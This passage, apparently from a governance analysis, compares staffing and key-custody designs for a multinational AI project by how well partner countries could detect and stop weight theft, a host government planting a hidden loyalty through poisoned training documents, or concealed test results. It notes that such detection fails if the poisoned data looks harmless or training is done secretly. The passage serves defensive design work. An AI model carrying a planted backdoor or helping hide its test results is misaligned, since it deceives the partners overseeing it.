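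| Divided by nationality | Detect: American administrators. Stop: Americans, if the thief is a partner; nobody, if it is their own government | Detect: American data staff; partners only by questioning the model. Stop: partners, by vote, but with little evidence | Detect: American testers. Stop: their managers; partners are unlikely to know |
| Mixed compartments | Detect: partner administrators in the group. Stop: the second signatory, unless the host takes over the machines | Detect: partners in the data group. Stop: the same people, by refusing to sign | Detect: partner testers. Stop: the same people, by refusing to close the report |
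| Mixed compartments with split custody | Detect: as above. Stop: as above, and a stolen backup is useless without the key | Detect: as above. Stop: as above, and four partners can refuse to decrypt the model | Detect: as above. Stop: as above, and four partners can refuse to decrypt the model |

The open design would be the quickest to work in and would need no extra staff. It would also give the partners the most witnesses, but a foreign intelligence service would have 1,000 people to target and would need to succeed with only one. The design seems acceptable for weak models but hard to justify for very capable ones.

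Dividing the project by nationality protects it fairly well against a partner's engineer, who never has access to the weights. It does worst on the other two problems, because everyone who could detect them works for the government that may have caused them. It could also be slow. If 150 of the 400 foreigners had skills that the closed teams needed, the project would have to find 150 cleared Americans to replace them or do without those skills.

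Mixed compartments keep most people away from the weights and still put a foreign witness on each important team. They probably make theft by a partner a little easier than the nationality rule does, because a few foreigners can reach the weights, although they need a second signature to move them. But they also give the partners a real chance of finding a planted loyalty or a concealed test result. That chance falls a lot if the poisoned documents look harmless, and it disappears if the host secretly trains the model somewhere else.

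The main drawback is delay, because an American who finishes a batch at midnight needs a foreigner to read it. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays. Keeping one American and one foreign signatory on duty around the clock in each of three groups would require 30 people, many of them experts who would rather be doing research. The project could avoid most of this staffing by letting routine changes wait until morning and keeping a night shift only for the weights.

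Split custody makes refusal more effective, because the partners could keep a suspect model from restarting even if they had been overruled inside the project. It adds no witnesses, and it would need a key officer on duty in each of nine countries, which would take about 45 people at the same staffing rate.

The delays could themselves be dangerous. Suppose hospitals in several countries are using the model when a fault appears on a Friday night, and the engineers have to shut it down, repair it and load it again. Five partner governments must release their shares first, and one of them wants to ask its minister. The project could let the host reload the model without their approval in an emergency, but a host that wanted to cheat could then declare a false emergency. It would be safer to keep an older, already approved model ready to run, though the hospitals would have to manage with it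 over the weekend.
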